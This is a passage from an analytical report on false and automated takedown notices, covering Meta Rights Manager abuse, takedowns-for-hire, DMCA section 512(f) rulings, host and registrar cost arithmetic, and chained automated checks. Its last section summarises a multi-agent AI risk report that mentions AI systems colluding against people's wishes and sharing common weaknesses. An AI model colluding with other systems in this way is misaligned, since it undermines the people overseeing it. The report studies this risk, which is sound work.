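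Most of this comes from the groups themselves. The Alliance doesn't claim to own everything it posted, so some of the posts may have infringed somebody's copyright. But people whose names appeared on the complaints told the Alliance they hadn't sent them, and other groups have boasted online about using copyright reports to remove pages. Together, this is fairly strong evidence of deliberate abuse, though it doesn't establish who sent each complaint.

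It is also hard to reconcile with Meta's description of its own process. Meta says a global team of trained professionals processes every report, partly to guard against fraudulent ones, and typically removes the content within a day if the report is valid. If the team did review the Bangladeshi complaints, it presumably checked whether they were complete but didn't find out who had really sent them. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that a form contains a name and an email address, but finding out whether the address belongs to the person named takes much longer.

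### Rights Manager and the Delhi lawsuits

Rights Manager is Meta's equivalent of Content ID. A rights holder uploads a video as a reference file, and software looks for matches on Facebook and Instagram. The rights holder then chooses whether to block a matching video, monitor it, take its advertising earnings or report it as a violation. Reporting it turns an automatic match into a formal complaint. The system works only if the reference file belongs to the person who uploaded it.

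Several Indian creators allege that scammers have registered the creators' videos as their own and then used Rights Manager, Meta's copyright protection tool, against them. One of the creators, Mohit Kumar, makes educational videos about business and AI. Bar and Bench's *Why are scammers getting Meta's copyright protection tool but not creators?* reports that, according to his lawyer, Kumar had applied for access to the tool three times without success. A judge at the Delhi High Court compared the situation to "giving the key to the robber" and not to the owner of the house.

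Meta told the court that it had reversed the strikes and restored the videos, and that it had never suspended Kumar's accounts. The reversals suggest that Meta no longer considered the complaints valid. There are only allegations about how the people behind the complaints got access to the tool. Meta agreed to give the court its criteria for access.

Another creator, the financial educator Pushkar Raj Thakur, says he lost dozens of videos to removals and restrictions. He is suing Meta and the alleged scammers for about 20 million rupees, and wants Meta to verify the identity of people who use Rights Manager. According to Bar and Bench's *Facebook's edit function misused to backdate posts and claim copyright*, Meta assured the court in July 2026 that it would not remove his videos over copyright strikes before the next hearing, or close his account for repeated strikes. The lawsuit in effect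 paused his strike count, and Meta could offer the same pause to anyone with a serious dispute about ownership.

LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Issues Summons On Stand-Up Comedian Pulkit Mani's Suit* (2026) reports that Meta restored two of Mani's Instagram videos after he sued over copyright strikes. Srivastava's *Delhi High Court seeks response from Centre, Meta on PIL* describes a public interest petition about similar misuse of copyright strikes. The court has asked Meta and the Indian government to respond. SFLC.in's *False Copyright Strikes on Meta Platforms* (2026) says that several creators have asked the digital rights group for help because scammers file false strikes against them, then demand money to stop. So far these cases show that the problem is serious enough to reach a court, but they don't show what share of Rights Manager complaints are false.

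### Takedowns for hire

In November 2026 The Dog Book, a seller of dog photo books, filed a lawsuit in Florida alleging that anyone can buy false complaints as a service. The Dog Book and its rival Remus Collection both sell books about individual breeds for $120 each. Van der Sar sets out the allegations, which no court has tested, in *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire*. The defendants have not yet appeared in the case.

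According to the complaint, Remus accused The Dog Book in August of copying, and one of Remus's principals and others then asked their Instagram followers to report The Dog Book for fraud. Instagram suspended The Dog Book's account on 7 September. Remus's lawyer agreed in writing that Remus would stop calling The Dog Book a fraud, but a replacement account went down a day later.

In early October Meta received six copyright notices about The Dog Book's posts, including photographs of Yorkshire Terriers and Dachshunds. All six listed "The dog book" as the rights holder, so the company appeared to be complaining about its own pictures. Meta still acted on the notices. A match between the rights holder's name and the account's name is an obvious reason to check again before removing anything, although such a complaint can be innocent, since a business might report an impostor that uses both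 its name and its photographs.

A man then contacted The Dog Book, claiming that he was responsible for the strikes and that a client was paying him $1,000 to get The Dog Book's accounts banned. He offered to withdraw the strikes and share the client's details if The Dog Book took its pages offline for 30 hours, so that he could collect his fee. The Dog Book went offline at one point but came back too early, and he complained that he hadn't been paid.

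If the messages are genuine, they are good evidence that somebody was selling takedowns, but weaker evidence about who was buying. The man said "Yes" when The Dog Book gave him a list of names that included Remus. However, he was trying to make a deal with the person asking, and had already offered to deceive his own client. He also forwarded messages he said came from that client, and a court may be able to trace those.

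The Dog Book says it has lost more than $600,000 and that the senders have moved on from copyright notices. Its Facebook accounts have recently received more than 400 reports of sexually explicit content, although, according to the complaint, they show only dogs, books about dogs and ordinary marketing. Switching to a different type of report took the senders no extra effort, and a platform that counted only copyright notices would miss most of the campaign.

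### One notice against a news story

A single false notice can remove an article from search results, so it can do serious damage even if the search engine doesn't count strikes. The Press Gazette story that disappeared in June 2026 was the second of two about Clickout Media, a company that has bought several news websites. The first was an investigation into how Clickout replaced the sites' journalists with AI-generated writers and filled their pages with links to offshore gambling.

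Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) examines the notice against that investigation. The sender, who used the name "US Hub", accused Press Gazette of copying the "entire content word for word, including all images" of a Verge article about Google's efforts against manipulated search results. The two articles were different, and Press Gazette had copied no text or images. Google also removed a follow-up story by Search Engine Land after a second complaint.

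Nobody has publicly identified the sender. Clickout Media had an obvious interest in making the investigation harder to find, but that doesn't prove it was responsible, and neither Techdirt nor Press Gazette says it was.

This notice doesn't look like an honest mistake. The sender claimed there had been several good-faith attempts to settle the matter, which Techdirt says never happened, and someone who had really written the Verge article would have known that Press Gazette hadn't copied it. Removing a news story from Google for only a few days can still achieve most of what the sender wanted, because a story gets much of its attention in its first days.

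False notices also repeatedly targeted articles in Byline Times, a British investigative site, in 2023. People who work in search optimisation told Waugh that rogue operators can take down the same page several times. DRF Corporation, the name behind the second Press Gazette removal, appears on more than 10,000 requests. Many of those could also be false, but the total doesn't show how many.

### Careless and malicious complaints

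In February 2026 the document-sharing site Scribd removed a federal court order that the law professor Eric Goldman had uploaded 15 years earlier. US federal court documents have no copyright. An agent for a writer of teaching materials had sent Scribd a notice listing dozens of links, including one to Goldman's file. To identify the works supposedly infringed, the agent cited an online shop with 863 items for sale.

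As Goldman recounts in *A First-Hand Look at the Messy Underbelly of DMCA 512(c) Takedowns*, the agent explained that she searches for her clients' names and keywords and goes through the results line by line. She wrote that, being human, she had "most likely clicked a line above or below the intended target". Scribd had already taken the file down, so she couldn't check what she had reported and asked Goldman for a picture of it. He sent her an archived copy, but by then she had retracted the notice. Scribd restored the file ten days after removing it.

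The agent was careless and the person who reported Press Gazette was almost certainly lying, but Scribd and Google received much the same notice, with a link, a supposed original, and a claim that the linked page infringed the original. In both cases the original had nothing to do with the page the sender wanted removed. Anyone who opened both links could have seen this without knowing the sender's motives.

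Some cases fall between the two. For years, a man who says he owns the rights to an old video game called *Cookie's Bustle* had material about it taken down through the trade body Ukie. The Video Game History Foundation investigated his claim and says he has never produced meaningful evidence of any enforceable rights. The takedowns had the same effect on people who posted videos about the game, whether or not he sincerely believed he owned it. Ukie has now suspended them.

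A platform can sometimes spot malice from a pattern, such as a burst of complaints from new email addresses about one target. But a photographer who discovers that someone has copied a whole portfolio may also open a new email account and report 20 pictures in an afternoon. If the platform blocks everyone who does that, it will block some of the people the procedure is meant to protect.

The sender's motive does matter once the target tries to undo the damage. YouTube suggests asking the complainant for a retraction, which is sensible if the complainant is someone like Goldman's correspondent, but an extortionist will want something in exchange. The scammers that SFLC.in describes demand money to stop sending notices, and the man who contacted The Dog Book offered to withdraw his strikes as part of a deal.

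A counter-notice avoids that negotiation, and Instagram says it won't count restored content against an account when it reviews the account for repeat infringement. But Instagram also says it has to give the complainant the contact details in the counter-notice. This was a formality for Goldman, but an archivist in Bangladesh would have to reveal their details to someone who may already have made threats.

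## Why is removing cheaper than checking?

Scribd and Google could have checked the notices against Goldman and Press Gazette by opening two links, which takes a minute or two. But a company has to pay for that time, while someone else bears most of the damage from a wrongful removal.

### The intermediary's arithmetic

Suppose that a complaint is valid with probability *p*, that reviewing it costs the intermediary *r*, and that a wrongful removal costs the intermediary *c*. A company that removes everything unread makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so each complaint costs it (1 − *p*)*c* on average. A company that reviews every complaint, with reviewers who are always right, pays *r* each time. Removing unread is therefore cheaper whenever

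*(1 − p)c < r.*

A hypothetical host receives 10,000 complaints a month, of which 95% are valid. A reviewer costs $40 an hour and spends six minutes on each complaint, so *r* is $4. A wrongful removal costs the host $30 on average, because staff have to answer angry emails and some customers leave. Removing content without review therefore costs an average of 0.05 × $30, or $1.50, per complaint. By skipping review, the host saves $2.50 per complaint, or $25,000 a month.

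By acting on complaints without reading them, the host also takes down 500 legitimate pages a month. If each removal costs the page's owner $400 in lost sales and wasted time, the owners lose $200,000 in total, eight times what the host saves. The host doesn't count this loss. If it had to pay for it, removing pages without reading the complaints would cost $21.50 per complaint, and the host would hire the reviewers.

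With these numbers, the host would review complaints only if more than about 13% of them were wrong. If *c* were below $4, reviewing would not pay even if every complaint were wrong. A free account may well be worth less than $4 to its host.

US law helps keep *c* low, because the immunity that comes with the counter-notice procedure removes what could have been a host's largest cost. Contracts can do the same for automated matching. Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns* points out that YouTube's terms of service protect the company when its matching system is wrong. The remaining costs are support work, lost business and occasional bad publicity. A search engine may avoid even these, because the site's owner isn't its customer and may never find out about the removal.

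### What a false notice costs its sender

The sender could check the complaint instead, but has even less reason to. Once a vendor's software is running, sending another notice costs almost nothing, while paying a person to check it is still expensive. Link-Busters was sending 10 million links a day in September, and looking at each one for a second would have taken about 350 people working full time.

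Fees can make this worse. Automattic suspects that vendors are paid by volume, and a vendor paid that way earns less whenever it drops a doubtful link. A flat fee would remove the direct reward, though clients might still choose a vendor by how many removals it advertises. Some vendors do keep people involved, such as Tracer, which has filed notices for Nintendo about AI-generated pictures of Mario. Its AI assistant finds cases and recommends action, and Plagiarism Today reports that people approve every action.

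Penalties could discourage senders from making false claims, and Congress provided one in section 512(f) of the DMCA. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes must pay the resulting damages, including legal fees, to the person accused or to the service provider. The same applies to lies in a counter-notice. The best-known payment is still the $125,000 that the voting-machine maker Diebold paid in 2004 after sending notices about its leaked emails, which students had published.

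The word "knowingly" has made such payments rare. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a 2015 case about a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, a federal appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. But it also held that a subjective good-faith belief is enough, even if it is unreasonable, and that the sender's thinking doesn't have to be "searching or intensive".

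Eric Goldman predicted that the sender of a takedown notice could defeat most lawsuits by testifying that they had considered fair use and decided it probably didn't apply. His blog post *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next* presents the Channel 781 ruling as an example.

### The Channel 781 ruling

Channel 781, the volunteer news group that lost its YouTube account days before a local election, sued the public access station under section 512(f). An early ruling let the case continue. On 18 August 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts ended the case without a trial, ruling that no reasonable jury could find that the station lacked a good-faith belief.

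The judge relied on what the station's employee Chris Wangler did before sending the notices. Wangler read an email and watched a YouTube video about fair use. He then wrote to a colleague that some of the group's short clips might qualify, but that videos "reproduced verbatim with zero editing or commentary" did not. The two agreed to report only videos that consisted entirely of the station's footage, apart from an added title. The judge concluded from this sorting that Wangler had considered fair use and reached a view.

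Channel 781 argued that the view also had to be reasonable. The judge called this an effort to "smuggle" an objective test into a subjective one, and disagreed with an earlier decision, *Moonbug*, that had seemed to treat carelessness as enough. The group also said the station wanted to censor it, but the judge held that such a motive would be irrelevant because the station had considered fair use.

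Even so, the videos did not necessarily infringe. The judge accepted that Wangler's analysis "may have been deficient" and, in a passage EFF quotes, said the court "would have reached the opposite conclusion" on fair use.

EFF, which represents Channel 781, thinks the ruling requires far too little of people who send takedown notices. Wangler ignored facts that matter to fair use, such as how little of each recording the group used and that the recordings showed public meetings. He gave little or no weight to whether the clips harmed any market for the footage. EFF also argues that the station should have lost even under the subjective test. There was evidence that the station believed people generally needed its permission to reuse footage, and that it objected to the group's criticism of local officials. The station sent the notices shortly after Channel 781 posted a campaign statement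 by the mayor that the station had mistakenly put online.

EFF's second argument is better. Congress wrote "knowingly", and it's hard to read that word as covering an honest mistake, however careless. A reasonableness test would also expose a photographer to liability for misjudging fair use, which lawyers often disagree about. But the evidence about motive bears on whether the station's belief was honest, and a jury could have weighed it. Under the ruling, the station didn't have to pay for fifteen removals and a disabled account, because of an email and a short video.

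EFF said in September that it planned to appeal to the First Circuit. No report of an appeal had appeared by early December, but the usual deadline is 30 days after judgment, so EFF may have filed one that went unreported. Until an appeals court rules, the decision doesn't bind other judges.

It is also unclear how the ruling applies to software. Wangler considered fair use, but a program that only matches images doesn't check for it. Plagiarism Today reads *Lenz* as allowing automated notices if the program takes fair use into account in some way, and expects it would be hard to hold someone liable if they set the system up as well as they could. However, one claim against Okularity, a company that sent automated notices, survived an early challenge.

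### Other suits over false notices

Eric Goldman's blog lists many section 512(f) cases, and most plaintiffs lost. One had to pay the other side $91,000. Automattic won against a sender of takedown notices, but by default judgment, which courts give when the defendant doesn't put up a defence. Alper Automotive won at trial and on appeal.

In Florida in 2025, a copyright owner won a case against a bookseller who had sworn in a counter-notice that Shopify removed his listing by mistake. The books turned out to be bootlegs. He too claimed a good-faith belief, but the court dismissed his claim that he had relied on his suppliers as "willful blindness". He lost because his research was inadequate, while Wangler's inadequate research won the Waltham station its case. The cases aren't equivalent, though, because the bookseller was selling pirated books and the station was reporting its own footage.

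A claim under section 512(f) may not stop the sender from filing more notices. In September 2026 a Texas court held that the section provides only for damages, not for orders against the sender, though some earlier courts had ordered senders to stop. The section can also block other legal claims. Later that month an Oregon court let an artist pursue a claim that a rival had lied to Etsy and Shopify, leading them to suspend online stores, but held that section 512(f) displaced the artist's separate claim for interference with business.

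Hiring a lawyer would probably not make sense for the hobbyist with the coffee website, because it would cost far more than the lost review was worth and the vendor would probably say that it had considered fair use. If the vendor is in the United States, the hobbyist could try the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal. In practice, a vendor can treat the expected penalty for a careless notice as close to zero.

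### What leaving a page up can cost

The host's calculation so far leaves out the risk of refusing a valid complaint. Leaving one infringing page online has an expected cost to the host of *L*, which includes the chance of a lawsuit. If the host ignores all complaints, each costs it *pL*. Reviewing still carries some of this risk because reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly refuse 2% of valid complaints, a review costs *r* + 0.02*pL*.

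With the other invented numbers unchanged, the host's cost per complaint is:

| Cost of leaving one infringing page up (*L*) | Remove unread | Review | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1.50 | $23.00 | $950.00 |
| $100 | $1.50 | $5.90 | $95.00 |
| $0 | $1.50 | $4.00 | $0.00 |

When *L* is $1,000, most of the cost of a review comes from the risk of a wrong refusal, and only $4 is staff time. Reviewing a complaint would therefore cost more than removing the content without reading the complaint, even if staff time were free. This may be why some companies don't review complaints they could easily afford to read.

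The safe harbour lets the host avoid *L* by removing the listed material quickly, even if the material turns out to be innocent.

Checking a complaint can even create new duties for the host. Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that a host that becomes aware of specific infringing material has to remove it promptly. If a reviewer notices an obviously pirated film next to the reported item, the host therefore has to remove the film too. By contrast, Ball and Dumaine report that the court in *Athos* held that notices a company has dealt with properly don't add up to knowledge of other infringements. The safe harbour therefore gives a host that only processes notices a reason to remove the listed items quickly, but no reason to remove anything else.

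### How far *Cox* changes the sum

In March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that knowing about customers' infringement doesn't by itself make a provider liable for it. The ruling lowers *L* in the table, but by different amounts for different companies.

The decision lowers *L* most for internet access providers. For them *c* is large, because acting on a notice can mean cutting off a paying customer, which Cox was already reluctant to do. Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin* reports that Cox terminated 32 subscribers despite more than 163,000 notices. Ignoring notices is now the cheapest choice for such a company, because it faces little prospect of liability. Ochoa would have preferred the two concurring justices' narrower reasoning, but welcomes one effect of the decision, because losing internet access is a disproportionate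 penalty for alleged infringement.

Search engines may benefit too. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) suggest that search engines could end up in much the same position as access providers if knowingly linking to infringing material doesn't show an intent to promote infringement.

Ochoa concludes that hosts still have a strong incentive to keep removing what copyright owners report, because they may still face direct liability for their own infringement and vicarious liability for profiting from infringement they could have controlled. Neither requires intent to infringe, and the safe harbour protects hosts from both.

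An early case, *Grecco v. Twitter*, shows how uncertain this is. A photographer's company said it had sent notices about 111 photographs and that Twitter had done nothing. Six days after the *Cox* decision, a federal judge in California let the case continue, partly because Twitter had itself displayed the photographs by leaving them up after the notices. This theory avoids *Cox*, which concerns liability for what other people do. In his blog post *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), Eric Goldman doubts that the reasoning would survive an appeal and suspects that the judge had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled.

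In June another federal court in California rejected a similar argument in a case against YouTube, where the copyright owner said YouTube had considered the requests and refused them. If other courts follow that decision, a host that reads a notice and refuses it would face less legal risk. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) similarly distinguishes a company with an active compliance programme from one that allegedly did nothing. Both the decision and this distinction would reduce the risk more for hosts that review notices than for hosts that ignore them all.

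Mass Law Blog says the Supreme Court's ruling for Cox removed the threat that made providers comply. Suzanne Hengl, a copyright lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, doesn't think the ruling is "a get-out-of-jail-free card" for ignoring notices. White & Case's *The cox effect* advises online marketplaces to keep robust takedown systems so that courts don't infer an intent to infringe.

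For access providers, Mass Law Blog is probably right. For hosts, the table suggests that even a large fall in *L* might change little. If *L* drops from $1,000 to $100, removing content unread is still the cheapest option by a wide margin, and it remains so until *L* falls to about $1.60. Below that, ignoring complaints is cheapest, so a lower *L* alone never makes reviews worth paying for. That would take a higher *c*, a cheaper review or a larger share of bad complaints.

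### Trustname's termination

*Cox* doesn't help registrars with phishing reports, because their duty to act on them comes from their contracts with ICANN. On 27 August 2026 ICANN terminated the accreditation of Trustname, a registrar that marketed itself as "bulletproof". This was the first termination for DNS abuse, according to *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) by NetBeacon, an institute that tracks such abuse.

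ICANN sent Trustname four breach notices in 78 days. The company then missed a deadline for fixing the problems, and had passed the limit of three breaches in 12 months. It can no longer sell domains under generic endings such as .com and .org.

Trustname's website described a "Golden Principle of Self-Doubt", under which the company erred on the side of the customer, contacted customers before acting, and let those who had seriously broken its rules move their domains elsewhere. An innocent owner would probably want some of this from a registrar. But according to the breach notices, Trustname took no action for weeks against domains that impersonated banks and a government tax agency, until ICANN intervened. That is very different from investigating a bad report promptly and rejecting it.

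ICANN also avoided punishing Trustname's customers. When it terminates a registrar, it moves the domains to another registrar at no extra cost and with the same expiry dates, so innocent websites can stay online.

Still, other registrars now know that they can lose most of their business if they do too little about abuse. The risk appears to be small. Eberhard Lisse, of the group for country-code registries, roughly estimated in July that ICANN sends 2,500 to 4,000 informal compliance notices a year, that 15 to 20 cases become formal breach notices, and that about half of those end in termination. With roughly 2,800 accredited registrars, that would be about one termination a year for every 300, and none before Trustname's had been over DNS abuse. But a cautious registrar might suspend a doubtful domain to avoid even a remote risk of so large a loss.

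### Does suspending too much cost registrars anything?

Farzaneh Badii had made a similar argument in July in *when ADC leads to bulk suspension and sweeps in innocent registrants*, which presents the case of the 73 suspended domains. Badii wrote that registrars face real consequences for doing too little about abuse but "essentially no cost for over-suspending", which makes bulk suspension without specific evidence the cheapest way to comply.

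Marc Trachtenberg, from the intellectual property owners' group, replied that a registrar that suspends a domain loses the renewal fees and the customer. He also thought that suspending too many domains carried compliance costs, and that no registrar would want a reputation for arbitrary suspensions.

Trachtenberg is right that *c* is more than zero, because a registrar loses money when it wrongly suspends a domain. Suppose it makes $3 a year from a domain that the customer would have kept for five years. A wrongful suspension then costs it $15. If 5% of complaints are wrong, suspending domains without reading the complaints costs an average of 75 cents per complaint, while reviewing them costs $4 each. Suspending without review is therefore still the cheapest way to comply, as Badii says.

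The registrar NiceNIC restored 4.29% of the domains it paused in April. If those were its mistakes and each review costs $4, a mistake would have to cost NiceNIC about $93 before reviewing became cheaper than pausing domains without review.

Trachtenberg's argument works better for large accounts. At $15 a domain, losing a customer with 73 domains would cost the registrar $1,095. Even at a 5% chance that the customer was innocent, the expected loss would be about $55, enough to review 13 of the domains properly. The registrar could also have checked its own records almost for free and found the four domains that reportedly were never in the account. If the description of the case is accurate, the registrar had good financial reasons to check but apparently didn't, perhaps because it was almost certain about the customer or because it never calculated the expected loss.

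Cox also gives Trachtenberg some support. Evidence at trial showed that the company kept serving known infringers to avoid losing revenue. A customer who pays for internet access every month is evidently worth some legal risk, but one who pays a few dollars a year for a domain may not be.

The point about reputation is weaker, because customers can react only to mistakes they hear about. Badii didn't name the registrar publicly, so it has probably lost little business over the case. Trachtenberg gave no example of ICANN penalising a registrar for suspending too many domains.

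Trachtenberg also thought that most registrars were responsible and cared about their reputation, and that the few bad ones would put revenue ahead of fighting abuse. He argued that the bad ones would hardly look for associated domains, so they were unlikely to suspend too many. That fits Trustname, and it may be true while the checks are voluntary. But if the checks become compulsory, a registrar that cares about neither its customers nor abuse will want the cheapest way to satisfy ICANN, and that could be to suspend the whole account. Lisse replied that the policy wasn't aimed only at responsible registrars.

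Badii proposed that registrars should have to give customers some way to complain about a suspension, even a simple form. This would reduce the customer's loss when the registrar is wrong. It would also raise *c* slightly, because someone would have to answer the complaints, and so give the registrar a little more reason to check first.

Automattic's staff read every copyright notice, even though the law would let them remove material without doing so. This need not contradict Badii, because Automattic rejects most of the notices it receives, 86% in the second half of 2025. If that were the share of invalid complaints, and each review cost $4, reading would save money once a wrongful removal cost Automattic more than $4.65. Even a slight concern for its reputation could make that worthwhile.

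It also receives few enough notices that people can read them. Reading its 2,431 notices at six minutes each would take about nine hours a week. Google would need 175,000 people working eight hours every day to spend six minutes on each of 14 million links.

The 86% includes incomplete notices, so it overstates the share of false claims, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. If 27% of notices led to a removal, which is Automattic's long-run rate, the break-even cost of a mistake would still be only about $5.50.

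The risk of refusing a valid complaint also matters less to Automattic. With 86% of notices invalid, and the earlier example's figures of $30 per wrongful removal and $1,000 in liability, reviewing would cost $6.80 per notice, while removing material without reading the notice would cost $25.80. The imaginary host in that example faces the same law and costs, but 95% of its complaints are valid, so it saves money by not reading them.

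## Do chains of automated systems fail in ways that single systems do not?

A host that removes pages without reading the complaints relies on the sender to have checked them. The sender may rely on the host to refuse anything doubtful. If so, a false complaint can pass through both companies unchecked, even though each has a checking procedure.

### Three checks that may amount to one

Suppose a complaint must pass three checks before a page comes down: the vendor's detection software, the vendor's review before sending, and the intermediary's review on arrival. Each one catches 80% of false complaints and misses 20%. If the checks are independent, the share of false complaints that gets past all three is

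*0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.*

If the two later checks accept the first result without checking, 20% get through, 25 times as many as if the three checks were independent. Even if they do this in only one case out of ten and work properly in the other nine, 2.7% get through, more than three times the independent figure.

Checks can also fail together even when none of them copies another, because some innocent pages are hard for any check to judge. All three could misjudge a fan page that looks like an official site. So 0.8% is closer to a best case than to a realistic estimate.

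The size of the mistake matters as well as its probability. Expected harm is the chance that a false complaint gets through, multiplied by the size of what the intermediary then switches off. For the coffee website with 300 pages, the average number of pages lost per false complaint is:

| | Host deletes one page | Registrar suspends all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.008 | 2.4 |
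| Later checks copy the first | 0.2 | 60 |

A host with effectively one check therefore does less damage per false complaint than a registrar with three independent checks. The registrar would need five checks of this quality to do less damage than the host.

If the vendor complains to several companies at once, the broadest action that any of them takes determines the size of the loss. Extra recipients also make a mistake more likely, because any one of them can act alone. Suppose a host and a registrar each act on 20% of false complaints. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts on a false complaint sent to both is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. Itch.io's host closed its case, but the registrar's case stayed open and the domain went down.

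The 80% is invented, but some intermediaries do reject many complaints. Levy (2026), a lawyer at the registrar Tucows, forwarded figures for two other registrars, Namecheap and Spaceship, to the ICANN group working on associated domain checks. In 2025 the two registrars received 432,796 phishing reports and confirmed phishing in 116,871 (27%). Some of the other reports may have been right, since a phishing page can disappear before anyone looks at it, but these registrars clearly don't just accept the sender's word.

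### Four ways for a chain to fail

A registry that finds a domain on three blocklists may count this as three pieces of evidence, even if two of the lists copied the third. Suppose there is one abusive domain for every 100 innocent ones, and a list flags abusive domains 20 times as often as innocent ones. A domain on one list then has about a 17% chance of being abusive. If it is on three independent lists, the chance is almost 99%. If two of the lists copied the third, the chance is still about 17%, and a registry that suspends the domain for being on three lists will usually be wrong. Similarly, anyone who saw that both Google and Radix had acted against the .online domain could have thought that both companies had found a problem, even if perhaps only one of them had examined the domain.

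Information can also disappear between systems. The person or program that finds a page may have a screenshot, a reason for suspicion and some doubts, but the next company might receive only a link and a category from a short list. In the itch.io case, a complaint about a fan page reached the registrar as "fraud and phishing", and the founder's reply either never arrived or went unread. According to Techdirt, neither word fitted the page, and the label may have contributed to the loss of the whole domain. More careful review may not solve this problem, because the reviewer may still lack the facts needed to decide correctly.

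Some actions trigger others. A removal adds a strike, and enough strikes close an account. Confirmed abuse on one domain can lead a registrar to search the customer's whole portfolio, as in the reported suspension of 73 domains. If ICANN makes such searches compulsory, and 1% of the phishing reports that Namecheap and Spaceship confirmed were mistaken, they could trigger up to about 1,170 searches a year. Domain Incite points out that searches on this scale would require a lot of staff time or "a potentially unreliable AI".

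The last mechanism is deadlock, a computer science term for two processes that each wait for the other to finish. With the .online domain, Radix was waiting for Google to clear the listing, but Google needed a working domain before it could do so. Each rule was reasonable by itself. The problem would not appear in either company's error rate, and waiting longer would not have solved it.

### A $23.7 million book and a stock market crash

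People who worry about interacting programs often cite two cases unrelated to takedowns. In one, two Amazon sellers in 2011 were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 biology book. Eisen's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how a biology lab found the prices and worked out the rules behind them.

Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

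*0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.*

The prices rose by about 27% a day, and the higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, and the other seller's followed it down to $134.97. Eisen assumes that somebody noticed. At 27% a day, a price starting near those lower levels would have taken around 51 days to reach the peak.

Both rules made some sense. Eisen guesses that the more expensive seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if an order came in, which would explain the markup. Either rule would have produced an ordinary price against a rival with a fixed price. The price ran away only because the two rules interacted, so this is a clear case of a failure that a single system would not have had. A maximum price in either program would have prevented it.

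The other case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 1,000 points in minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official investigation. At 2:32 pm, with investors already nervous, a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

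High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, bought some of the contracts and soon began to resell them. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For example, if the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, a program with this rule sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then double the volume by passing contracts among themselves, the program sells 1,800, even though nobody new wants to buy. In one period of about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with.

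At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

A pause helped when it applied to everyone in a market, but could make things worse when each firm paused separately. In the market for individual shares, many firms had their own automatic shutdowns, and as those firms stopped trading or cut back, some shares had almost no buyers left. A few trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000. The regulators concluded that one firm's withdrawal may do little harm, but a crisis can develop if many firms withdraw at once.

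| | Book prices | Flash crash | Takedowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| What interacted | Two pricing programs | A selling program, fast trading programs and linked markets | Detection software, complaint queues, blocklists and domain controls |
| Speed | One round a day, probably for weeks | Seconds to minutes | Hours to days |
| How the harm grew | By about 27% a round | Higher volume led to more selling | In one jump from a page to a domain or account |
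| What stopped it | Probably a person | A five-second automatic pause | Usually a person, sometimes only after publicity |

The book prices and the flash crash were loops in which each program's output repeatedly changed the next program's input. Takedowns differ because a complaint usually travels in one direction and then stops, and the harm from the itch.io complaint came in a single step.

Takedowns could create a feedback loop that develops over months rather than minutes. If an intermediary gave less scrutiny to vendors with high removal rates, their removal rates would rise further, and they would then get even less scrutiny. There is no good evidence that this has happened.

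Speed wasn't the main problem in the itch.io case either, because the registrar had days to check the link. Slowing down a takedown helps only if someone uses the extra time to check the complaint.

The five-second pause also worked because other traders could make money by buying when prices were too low, whereas nobody makes money by restoring a stranger's website. After the market closed, exchanges undid some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. A website owner may have to ask several companies separately to reverse what they did.

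### Experiments on interacting AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes three ways groups of AI systems can fail. Systems with the same goal may fail to cooperate (miscoordination), systems with different goals may work against one another (conflict), or systems may cooperate when people don't want them to, as when pricing programs keep prices high (collusion). The itch.io takedown is closest to miscoordination, since neither BrandShield nor the registrar seems to have wanted the whole site offline, but it doesn't fit neatly because the two companies didn't share a goal.

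A more directly relevant warning in the report is that many AI agents may soon run on a few underlying models, so they could share the same weaknesses. If a vendor and a registrar both used the same model to judge whether a page was phishing, they might make the same mistakes without exchanging a message. The three-check model would then give a figure closer to 20% than to 0.8%. It is not known whether vendors and registrars use the same models.

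The report also includes a small experiment on how facts disappear as text passes through AI systems. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article several times in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and answered the questions using each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If each rewrite reduced that share by the same proportion, the reduction was about 6% per rewrite, and the share would have been around 80% after three.

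This is weak evidence about takedowns. Both models are now old, and the instructions to change the style made the model likely to drop details. A company that forwards a complaint unchanged doesn't lose details this way. The finding would matter more if vendors, hosts and registrars each used a language model to summarise complaints for the next company.

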